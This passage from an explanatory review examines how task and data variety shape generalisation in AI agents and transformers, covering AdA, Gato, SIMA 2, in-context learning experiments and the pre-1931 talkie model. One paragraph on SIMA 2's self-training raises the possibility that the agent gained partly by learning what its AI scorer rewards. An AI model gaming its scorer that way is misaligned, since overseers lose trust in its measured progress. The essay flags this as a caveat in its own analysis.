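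Most random tasks were again unsuitable, so DeepMind used two methods to choose tasks. One compared AdA with a policy that did nothing, much as before. The other kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The estimate counted only the last trial, so the archive dropped tasks that were hard at first but easy by the end and kept those the agent still had not mastered after several attempts. Both methods strongly improved performance and reduced the practice needed.

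AdA depended on several things besides task variety. Its adaptation to unseen tasks improved steadily with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the richness of the training tasks. The largest models had more than 500 million weights and were, as far as the team knew, the largest anyone had trained from scratch with RL. A standard recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, did not learn to adapt in these tasks. Networks that could look back at particular past moments did, and a transformer did best. Varied tasks reward an agent for learning from its own experience, but the agent also needs a design that can store that experience.

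On hand-designed tasks it had not trained on, AdA adapted about as quickly and as well as human players who had practised in the environment. This is a stronger result than the first XLand agent's because it covers rules that the agent has to discover. However, the comparison only covers tasks inside AdA's own environment, and the human players could also have learned tasks outside it, such as a card game.

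### Gato: many tasks in one network

DeepMind's Gato took nearly the opposite approach. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They used the method behind language models, turning everything the network observed or did into a sequence of tokens and training it to continue recorded examples. The same weights produce words, button presses or joint movements, depending on the context.

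Task counts are an unhelpful way to compare Gato with an XLand agent. Gato trained on far fewer tasks than the XLand agent's 3.4 million, but its tasks varied far more, because all XLand tasks share one body, one set of controls and one kind of goal.

Gato's common format removes the barrier that kept AlphaZero's chess network from taking in a Go position. But Gato trained on all 604 of its tasks, and a network could in principle do them by storing 604 separate skills. Doing many tasks therefore shows capacity, but doesn't by itself show that practice on one task helped with another. Measuring generality requires holding some tasks back from training and comparing the trained network on them with one that starts from scratch, as the half-hour experiments in XLand did.

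### Game-playing agents built on language models

AdA and the XLand agents started from random weights, so everything they knew came from the game. More recent agents start from a language model. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast version of Google's Gemini model that takes in images as well as text. The team fine-tuned it mainly on recordings of people playing, with each stretch of video paired with an instruction and the player's key presses and mouse movements. They then trained it with RL on tasks whose results a program could check. Training covered seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent sees only the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse.

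The team kept several games out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. SIMA 2 also clearly beat SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game. With a person giving it instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training. People with general gaming experience who were new to the games succeeded at about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from ASKA. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

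Two results suggest that SIMA 2 learned to act from the game data and that its language model helped it apply that skill elsewhere. Without the game training, Gemini could hardly play. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games, and the more capable Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent, despite considerable effort on the prompts. SIMA 1, which trained on most of the same games but learned language from scratch from the annotations on its gameplay data, coped badly with new games. The comparison with SIMA 1 isn't clean, because SIMA 2's training also included an additional game, RL and written-out reasoning.

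The instructions in SIMA 2's game training data were all in English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and even one written as an axe emoji and then a tree emoji. This ability can only have come from the language model it is built on.

A game that is new to SIMA 2 may still be familiar to Gemini, the model it is built on. There is a lot of writing about Minecraft on the web, so Gemini had probably learned what the game's monsters look like and how to make its tools before SIMA 2 played it. ASKA is a better test because it first came out in 2024, and worlds created for the test are better still. The team made such worlds with Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description. SIMA 2 found its way to landmarks in realistic streets and landscapes, although it had trained only in video games and research environments.

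After training on games, SIMA 2 scored 15 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a maths test and nearly 20 per cent lower on a test of graduate-level science. *SIMA 2* describes these losses as modest, which is fair for an agent that learned to play ten games, but they show that narrow data can reduce general ability even when developers mix in some of the original training material, as they did here.

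SIMA 2 can also practise without human players. One copy of Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy of Gemini watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, which is used to train SIMA 2. In the game ASKA, the agent at first reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training it passed all of them. Since the same scorer guided the training and graded the result, some of the gain could come from learning what the scorer rewards rather than from playing better. But the agent also got much further in the game, and built a shelter within an hour. In worlds generated by Genie 3, practice in city scenes improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes.

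This weakens the worry that environments will run short, at least in number. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. A generator of endless worlds doesn't settle Ngo's question of which environments would lead to general intelligence, and a person or a model still has to decide what the agent should do in them.

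A more striking result came in 2026 from agents that were not trained for games. According to Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore*, a Romanian news report, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in 27 hours, starting in a randomly generated world. They were general-purpose coding agents like those software engineers use. They divided the work by text message and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, fixing the many that failed, until they killed the dragon that ends the game. People monitored the run for safety but gave no help.

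These agents wrote code instead of steering by mouse, so they avoided what was hardest for SIMA 2. Their success therefore owes a lot to the scaffold, as well as to what the model had learned about programming and Minecraft. Even so, they kept to one goal for more than a day despite repeated failures, whereas an XLand game lasts two minutes. Game data was evidently not necessary for that degree of agency.

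Minecraft is so well known that it is a poor test of how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that people still learn a random new game much faster than the most advanced AI models, largely because people bring years of experience of the world to it. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported this in *Sztuczna inteligencja przegrywa z człowiekiem. Nowe gry obnażają jej słabość*. The argument predates the models of November 2026, the best of which score above 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games.

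## Small transformers: how varied data must be before a model learns from examples

The Adaptive Agent's ability to pick up new tasks depended on more than the variety of its training tasks, so it is hard to tell what variety alone contributed. It is even harder with a language model such as GPT-3, because nobody has sorted its training text into tasks. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial data, where they can separately control the number of tasks, how often each appears and how the examples are arranged. For some artificial tasks they can also calculate the best possible answer, so they can work out which method a model has learned as well as how often it is right. This is the cleanest evidence available on what variety does, though the tasks are very simple.

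### Properties of the data that produce in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. Alternatively, it could learn in context, by finding a matching drawing earlier in the sequence and copying that label.

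To find out whether a model learned from the examples or recalled memorised labels, the team tested it on characters it had never trained on. Each test sequence showed four drawings of each of two characters, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Another test included no example of the character the model had to label, so only memorised labels could help.

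Four properties of the training data strengthened in-context learning:

- Bursts. In a bursty sequence, the character in question appeared three times among the first eight drawings. Ordinary text is similar, since an unusual name may occur several times in one article and then not again for months.
- Many rare characters. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the team reached by rotating and flipping the drawings.
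- Changeable labels. In some runs a character had several possible labels and kept one of them only within a sequence.
- Varied drawings. Training on 20 people's versions of each character worked better than repeating a single image, which surprised the team.

In-context learning emerged only when the data had both bursts and a large number of characters. Each makes memorising harder or less useful, while looking back through the sequence still works.

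A very uneven distribution suppressed in-context learning. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of each character proportional to 1/rankᵅ. When α is 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned from context but memorised almost nothing. When α is 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. The model then memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. With more skew, it no longer learned from context. At α = 3, three characters make up 97 per cent of the data. Word frequencies in natural languages have an α of about 1, which may help explain why language models both memorise and learn from context, although the team warns that the best value could differ in other training set-ups.

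The data alone was not enough. The team took two kinds of recurrent network, matched to the transformer in depth and number of weights, trained them on the same sequences, and searched widely for good settings. Neither ever did better than chance on new characters.

### How many tasks are enough

These experiments identify helpful properties but do not show how much variety a model needs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues measured this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using linear regression, where exact formulas give the best answers.

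Each task in their experiment is a list of eight numbers, w. An example consists of an input x, which is another list of eight numbers, and an output:

y = w·x + noise

Here w·x means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the results. The model receives up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each y from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers draw a pool of M tasks at random, and every training sequence uses a w from that pool. This lets them change the number of tasks while keeping the number of sequences the same.

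A model could solve this problem in two ways. The pool solution averages the tasks in the pool, giving more weight to those that fit the examples seen so far:

estimate of w = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ, where sᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The weights sᵢ add up to 1, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible error on tasks from the pool. Ridge regression makes no use of the pool and works for any w:

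estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, one per row, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few examples. If new tasks come from the same normal distribution that the researchers used to fill the pool, no method does better on average.

An example in which w is a single number shows how much the pool solution and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 1, and a new task gives 20 examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The squared errors add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5 for w = 1 and 20 × 2.25 = 45 for w = −1. The pool solution therefore weights the two values in the ratio e^−2.5 to e^−22.5, so w = 1 receives all but about two billionths of the total. At x = 1, the pool solution predicts about 1, while ridge regression predicts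 20 × 0.5 / (20 + 1), or about 0.48, close to the examples' 0.5. More such examples would move ridge regression's prediction closer to 0.5 and the pool solution's even closer to 1.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the pool solution, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find where the model switched, the team kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. The extra data made the model more like the pool solution at 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks but more like ridge regression at 2¹⁵ (32,768), so the threshold lies between the two. Above it, the model did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

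The model had plenty of chances to memorise the pool, since its standard training used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. It also wasn't just remembering the pool imprecisely. The researchers blurred the pool solution to allow for tasks near the known ones and tuned the blur to do as well as possible on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

This result bears on Ngo's argument that training has no principled way to reward a system for doing well on tasks it has never seen. Training gave no such reward here, and the pool solution would have scored better on the training tasks, but the model still learned the more general method. The objective therefore did not determine what the model learned. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. However, the new tasks were all linear regression, so this is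 a much smaller generalisation than the one Ngo had in mind.

The threshold also depends on the model and the problem. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but worsened the predictions. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks when w had 8 entries, 2¹⁵ when it had 16 and 2¹⁶ when it had 32. It only doubled each time the number of entries doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the training tasks did not need to cover that space densely.

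### The range of tasks

A training set can contain many tasks that all vary in the same few ways. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically for a simplified one-layer transformer, again on linear regression. The training tasks come from several groups, and each group uses only certain directions in the space of possible w.

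Suppose x lists a house's size, age and distance from a station, and each task is a city with its own prices. In some training cities price depends only on size, and in the others only on age. The theory predicts that the model can learn from examples how prices work in a city where both matter, although it never trained on one. It also predicts that the model can't do this for a city where distance matters.

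More precisely, when the prompts are very long, the expected squared error is only the noise variance σ² for any task that combines directions from training. For tasks at an angle θ to all of those directions, it is:

error = q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of directions that the training tasks covered. At 30 degrees the avoidable part of the error is a quarter of its maximum. At 90 degrees the model does no better than if it always answered zero. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a transformer with the GPT-2 design, including on some curved functions. They think this explains why other researchers disagree about whether in-context learning works out-of-distribution: in the successful cases, the new tasks may have been combinations of the training tasks.

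Covering every direction in training is not always enough for a transformer to solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues drew their tasks at random, and any 32 tasks drawn that way cover all eight directions, yet a transformer trained on so few failed on new ones. Kwon's groups supplied unlimited different tasks, so the model had no fixed list to memorise.

Variety can also speed up learning. When a transformer learns to learn from examples, its loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. If two groups of tasks share some directions, training on either group teaches the model those directions, so it learns them first and the rest soon after. This shortens the slowest phase by an estimated maximum of about 17 per cent, and not at all if the groups share nothing or are identical. The calculation assumes very small starting weights and approximates how the shared and unshared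 directions grow together.

### Variety of structures in language

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) asked a similar question about grammar. Their models learned through ordinary weight updates rather than in context. The models had to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in the training data but as subjects in the test.

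Transformers coped well with words in new positions, but they had done so badly on this test that some researchers thought they were inherently poor at using structures in new positions. Moisio and colleagues noticed that the training data had about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase. They added more ways, one at a time, without ever including the tested combination.

| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy on the test, per cent |
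|---|---|
| Original structures, with 60 per cent more sentences | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4 |

Adding more sentences with the old structures made no difference to accuracy, which had been 2.1 per cent without them. The verb tenses are a useful check because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. The team predicted that they would not help, and the small rise in accuracy was well within the variation between training runs.

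In a second experiment, Moisio and colleagues built 120 training sets of almost equal size in a toy language of commands, varying the number of invented verbs, verb phrases and sentence patterns. Accuracy on a held-out item was 0 to 3 per cent when the training set contained few others of its type and rose to between 60 and 90 per cent when it contained many. This held equally for structures and words.

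Adding the wrong type of variety could reduce accuracy. With 90 invented verbs in the data, accuracy on the held-out verb was 93 per cent, but it fell to 76 per cent when the team also added 90 verb-phrase patterns, probably because each pattern and verb then had fewer examples. On a harder set of grammatical tests, all the changes together raised average accuracy only from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent, and some of that gain came from changing the formulas' format.

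### Generalisation that fades

In-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough. Chan's team had trained for about 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used much the same handwriting task but continued most runs for 50 million steps. Accuracy on sequences with reassigned labels rose, peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline. Accuracy declined even though copying labels from the context was enough to solve every training sequence.

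Extra layers did not prevent the decline in in-context learning. More characters slowed it, and a frequency distribution with α = 1 delayed it, so the data properties that encourage in-context learning also help preserve it. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the team trained the model, but the model then memorised little or nothing. The team suggests that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the network, and that the model ends up relying on memorised labels because a drawing never exactly matches an earlier one.

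In-context learning competes with the method that eventually replaces it, but also benefits from it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that this method is a hybrid of memory and context that shares parts of the network with in-context learning. In their set-up, in-context learning could appear quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning lasts.

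A theory from October 2026 explains why the general method might come first. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied artificial documents drawn from D topics, where a topic is a fixed set of frequencies for K words. A model can predict the next word by counting the words so far, whatever the topic:

probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K)

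With a vocabulary of 32 words, the counting rule gives a word that makes up four of the first ten a probability of 5/42, or about 0.12. A model can instead memorise the topics and work out which one the document belongs to. That gives better predictions on familiar topics, but the model has to learn roughly D × K numbers, or about 16,000 for 512 topics. It therefore needs far more than D × K words of training text, while the amount needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on D. With more topics, the more general counting rule thus remains the best available method for longer. Small transformers followed these predictions closely, and their loss on new topics rose again once they had memorised the training topics.

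Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a sufficiently powerful and well-trained model must eventually specialise if it gets unlimited data. This seems to conflict with the regression experiments, in which more training above the threshold made models more general. Limited capacity could reconcile the two. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and varied the number of rules that generated the sequences. Below one threshold, the models memorised the rules. Above it, they generalised at first and memorised later, and the general phase grew longer as the number of rules approached a second, higher threshold. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above this second threshold generalisation lasts indefinitely, because the network can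 no longer reliably store and retrieve individual rules. That would fit the finding that larger transformers need more tasks to generalise. However, it is hard to rule out that generalisation fades slowly, because experiments can only train for a limited time.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) shows a similar split. The loss on training tasks always falls, but the loss on test tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

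### In-context learning from genomes

Most evidence that models can learn in context without being deliberately trained to do so comes from models of human language, so the ability could depend on something special about language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* using Evo2, a family of models that learned to predict the next letter of DNA. The largest Evo2 model has 40 billion weights and took nearly as much computing power to train as Qwen3-14B, the language model used for comparison.

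The team wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by flipping every bit or by copying the last bit into every position. Each prompt gave 1 to 128 examples of a rule and then a new string. The team encoded the strings as DNA letters for Evo2 and as digits for Qwen3, choosing the letters and digits afresh for every trial. An answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

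Both the Evo2 and Qwen3 models improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40 per cent right, and Qwen3-14B got almost 35 per cent. A baseline that always repeated the most common answer in the prompt did worse and did not improve with more examples.

The comparison between the two families is unfair to Qwen3. Evo2's training data contained long runs of a few repeated letters, whereas long runs of digits are rare in ordinary text. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5 per cent of the time in this test, but it does so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. It also improved enormously when the team used actual 0s and 1s, probably because its training data already included such problems. Breslow and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context,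 and do not claim that it does so better than Qwen3.

That is enough to count against the idea that a single kind of data produces only narrow mechanisms. Evo2 was not trained to infer rules about bit strings, yet it can do so to some extent, so it partly learned a general way of using examples from DNA. Its knowledge is still narrow, since it knows nothing about language that would help with a question in English. DNA is also less uniform than its four letters suggest. It contains repeats, recurring patterns and links between distant positions, which may be the same kinds of property that Chan and colleagues found useful in their sequences. Evo2 also mixes attention layers with another type, so in-context learning does not require a pure transformer, even though Chan's recurrent networks failed at it.

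### From small models to large ones

Tasks in web text are hard to count, because translating from French could be one task or a separate one for each subject and style. Without a count, nobody can say whether a language model's data is above a threshold like the one found in regression. The threshold would differ anyway, since a large model can memorise more but also trains on far more varied material.

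For similar reasons, it is uncertain whether fading occurs in large language models. Singh's team did not test them, and text has both the rare items and the uneven frequencies that delayed fading in the team's experiments. They thought these properties might explain why nobody had reported fading in language models by 2023. They saw a greater risk of fading in small language models that developers train for unusually long to make them cheap to run.

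Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The grammar results suggest that researchers blamed the transformer for failures caused by a shortage of structures in one dataset.

The regression models may not learn from examples the way large language models do. They were trained only on lists of examples, each list drawn from a single task, which is close to direct practice at in-context learning. Breslow and colleagues consider this distinct from the ability that emerges in large models trained on natural data. They cite a model that trained on linear and cosine functions but failed on combinations of the two, whereas language models can learn many kinds of problem from a prompt. If they are right, the regression thresholds are good evidence that variety can change which method a model learns, but weak evidence of how much variety a language model needs.

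## Language models trained on the web and on text from before 1931

Nobody can count the tasks in web text, but researchers can change the text a model learns from and keep the rest of its training the same. The most useful such experiment compares a model trained on the web with one trained on text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. Interpreting it requires some idea of why learning to predict text would teach a model anything else.

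### Why predicting text trains many skills

A language model is pretrained only to predict the next token, but different tokens require different skills. Completing "The capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and completing "37 + 48 =" requires addition. Predicting a word near the end of a detective story may require keeping track of who was in the library. The loss is an average over all these tokens, so any skill that improves predictions on some of them will lower it.

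How much a skill lowers the loss depends on how often it helps predict the text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the model learns to add, and its probability for these tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0000045. Learning a common spelling or turn of phrase lowers the average loss far more. Training will therefore probably pick up frequent patterns first and rarer skills later, if the network is large enough and the training long enough.

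A network can also memorise answers. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and a large network could store them all. With three-digit numbers there are 810,000, and most of them will seldom or never appear in the training text. A method for adding takes up less of the network and covers every case. The small transformers could similarly either memorise or learn a general method, and they were more likely to learn the general method when there were many rare tasks. Web text contains many such tasks.

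### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before 2019, developers usually built language systems with what Ngo calls the task-based approach. They trained a translation system on sentences paired with their translations, and a summariser on articles paired with summaries. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was trained only to predict web text, yet it could answer questions about a passage, translate and summarise at a rudimentary level.

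To get a summary from GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. By the usual measure, the summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 did better at answering questions, and on one test of conversation about a passage it matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on the test's roughly 127,000 examples. It could also translate some French, although the researchers had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data.

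GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested its in-context learning by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of three-digit ones and only 9 per cent of five-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

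These results surprised people who had expected each task to need its own system, and led some researchers to take the hard paths hypothesis less seriously. But they did not show that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do tasks missing from their training distribution, because the training text contained examples of these tasks even though nobody had chosen them for training. People on the web write "TL;DR" above real summaries and put English translations after French quotations. For most tests of a web-trained model, it is hard to know how much similar material the model has already processed, a problem known as contamination.

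### A model from 1930 and its twin

One way around this is to train only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a "vintage" language model, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States.

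For comparison they built a "modern twin" with the same architecture, which trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Both models learned to predict text, and both used the same amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

That is about a fifteenth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Few comparisons of large models isolate the effect of training data this well. The two models have the same architecture, objective and amount of computation, so a difference between them should come from the data.

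Comparing the two models isolates the effect of the training data as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the data's date. The developers advise caution on this point in the documentation for talkie-lm, the project's software, because the two collections also differ a lot in subject matter. Patents, newspapers and court decisions would differ from the web even if both came from the same year.

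The two models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, so the web has no special role in producing these skills, at least at this scale. Old books also contain arguments, stories, sums and explanations, and a model that learns to predict them picks up much the same abilities.

Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing these roughly halved the gap. The rest of the gap is probably due to the difference in subject matter and the poor quality of much of the old text. This fits the idea that facts come directly from the training text, while more basic skills can come from many kinds of text.

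### Learning Python from examples

Equal scores in numeracy are not evidence of generality in the stronger sense, because both models were trained on arithmetic. Programming is a better test because Python appeared in 1991, so its notation and purpose are out-of-distribution for talkie. Talkie's training data does, however, cover Python's ingredients, such as arithmetic, logic and the idea of following instructions in order.

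Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt contained some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. This is a generous measure. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

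1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is already 63 per cent when p is 1 per cent.

The models trained on pre-1931 text still did far worse than those trained on the web, though they improved slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct solution they produced was either a one-line program, such as one that added two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The best of these solutions involves a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and wrapping round at the end. If a is 0 and z is 25, the letter w is 22, and

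encoding: (22 + 5) mod 26 = 1, which is b

Here "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The prompt then gave the name of a decoding function and a description of it, and talkie had to write the code. It reproduced the encoding line with the plus sign changed to a minus:

decoding: (1 − 5) mod 26 = 22, which is w

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Copying alone would have failed, since moving the letters another five places doesn't decode the message. But the change is a single character, few other single-character changes would give a sensible program, and talkie had many attempts. Text from before 1931 also explains that subtraction undoes addition, and some of it discusses ciphers. A cautious reading is that talkie combined a familiar idea with a notation it had just been shown, which is some generalisation but much less than learning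 to program.

The modern models had code in their training data, whereas the vintage models had to learn to code from the prompt. The gap between them therefore shows how much it helps to train on relevant text, but not that training on the web makes a model better at learning new things in general. Testing that would require a task that is equally new to both.

It is unclear how far the improvement with scale continues. The team planned to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but seems not to have done so by early December. It also estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, and that this would be enough to train a model at the level of the original ChatGPT.

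In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) points out that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, but talkie can't, "not really". However, the person would have weeks to practise, which would change their brain, while talkie had a few examples in its prompt and its weights stayed fixed.

### Fine-tuning the twins to repair software

A developer known as ricdomolm has since given both twins that kind of practice, and reports the results in *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*. Each model trained on 100,000 recorded runs of agents fixing software problems, with the same settings and number of steps. The models were then tested, using a simple scaffold, on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. To solve a task, a model has to find the fault and change the code so that the project's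 tests pass.

The vintage model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks in five runs of the test, an average of 4.5 per cent. The web model solved 31, 23 and 23 in three runs, an average of 5.8 per cent. The averages differ by fewer than six tasks, a little under two standard errors. The standard error covers only variation between test runs. A second round of training might also have given different scores, but ricdomolm fine-tuned each model only once.

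Talkie's pretraining text contained almost nothing about computers, yet it learned to repair some real software and did nearly as well as its web-trained counterpart. The fine-tuning data must have supplied most of what it knew about code, as well as the routine of reading files, running commands and checking the output, which no one had described by 1930. The old books in Talkie's pretraining text describe many people pursuing goals, and that may have helped, but the experiment can't separate this effect from other influences.

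These scores are close to zero, and pretraining might make a larger difference among better models. As a rough comparison, *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports 18.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for a modern model with only 1.7 billion weights. That model trained on 400,000 recorded runs, four times as many as the twins, and was tested on a slightly different set of tasks. Something other than size evidently held both twins back, perhaps the number of runs or what they had learned in pretraining. If it was pretraining, the web twin's 260 billion tokens were not enough to help much.

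### Scanning errors, leaks and help from modern models

Several flaws in talkie's training could distort the comparison with its twin. The most serious is the quality of the text. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so optical character recognition (OCR) software had to convert an image of every page into text. Older OCR programs work poorly on anything but clean scans with simple layouts. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff".

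Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Bad transcription alone can therefore make old text look much less useful for training than it is. Newer OCR systems based on language models are more accurate, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts, so it is developing its own OCR system and plans to transcribe the collection again.

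Scanning errors probably explain part of talkie's knowledge deficit, since a name that occurs only a few times is easy to lose. They explain its failure at Python less convincingly, because talkie did about as well as its twin in language understanding and numeracy despite the errors, and the Python examples in the prompt had none.

Some text from after 1930 leaked into Talkie's training data. This can happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a document or when an old book has a modern introduction. The team trained a classifier to find and remove such documents, but it missed some. Talkie's answers can correctly identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. They can also include a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

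There are two ways to estimate how much leaked. One is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes)

Levine and colleagues measured the model's surprise, in bits per byte, at descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. For example, a 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is expected if most of the later information is missing from the training data.

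The other way to check for leaks of later text is to ask the model about events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with several historical models in *A Language Model from 1913*, using Gemini to judge the answers. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further information for 34.5 per cent of 719 events from before its cutoff, and for almost none of 1,025 later ones. When the judge ignored the year, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. So the leaks were small, at least for facts of this kind. Leaks would make talkie look more capable than it should, and therefore can't explain why it fell behind. They matter more for its successes, which a leaked description of a computer program could help explain.

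Modern models also helped to turn talkie into a chatbot. The team first fine-tuned it on requests and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then had it answer many requests and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating of how well it followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

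The chat version's manner is therefore weak evidence of what old text produces. The comparison with the twin should avoid this problem, because the twin is a base model with no chat training. But chat training evidently changed more than talkie's style. In the test by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base model gave a correct year and details for 2.9 per cent of the earlier events, against 34.5 per cent after chat training. Since the chat version still got almost nothing right about later events, most of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions rather than from new facts. A base model's low score can therefore greatly understate how much it has learned from its training text.

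### Other models with a historical cutoff

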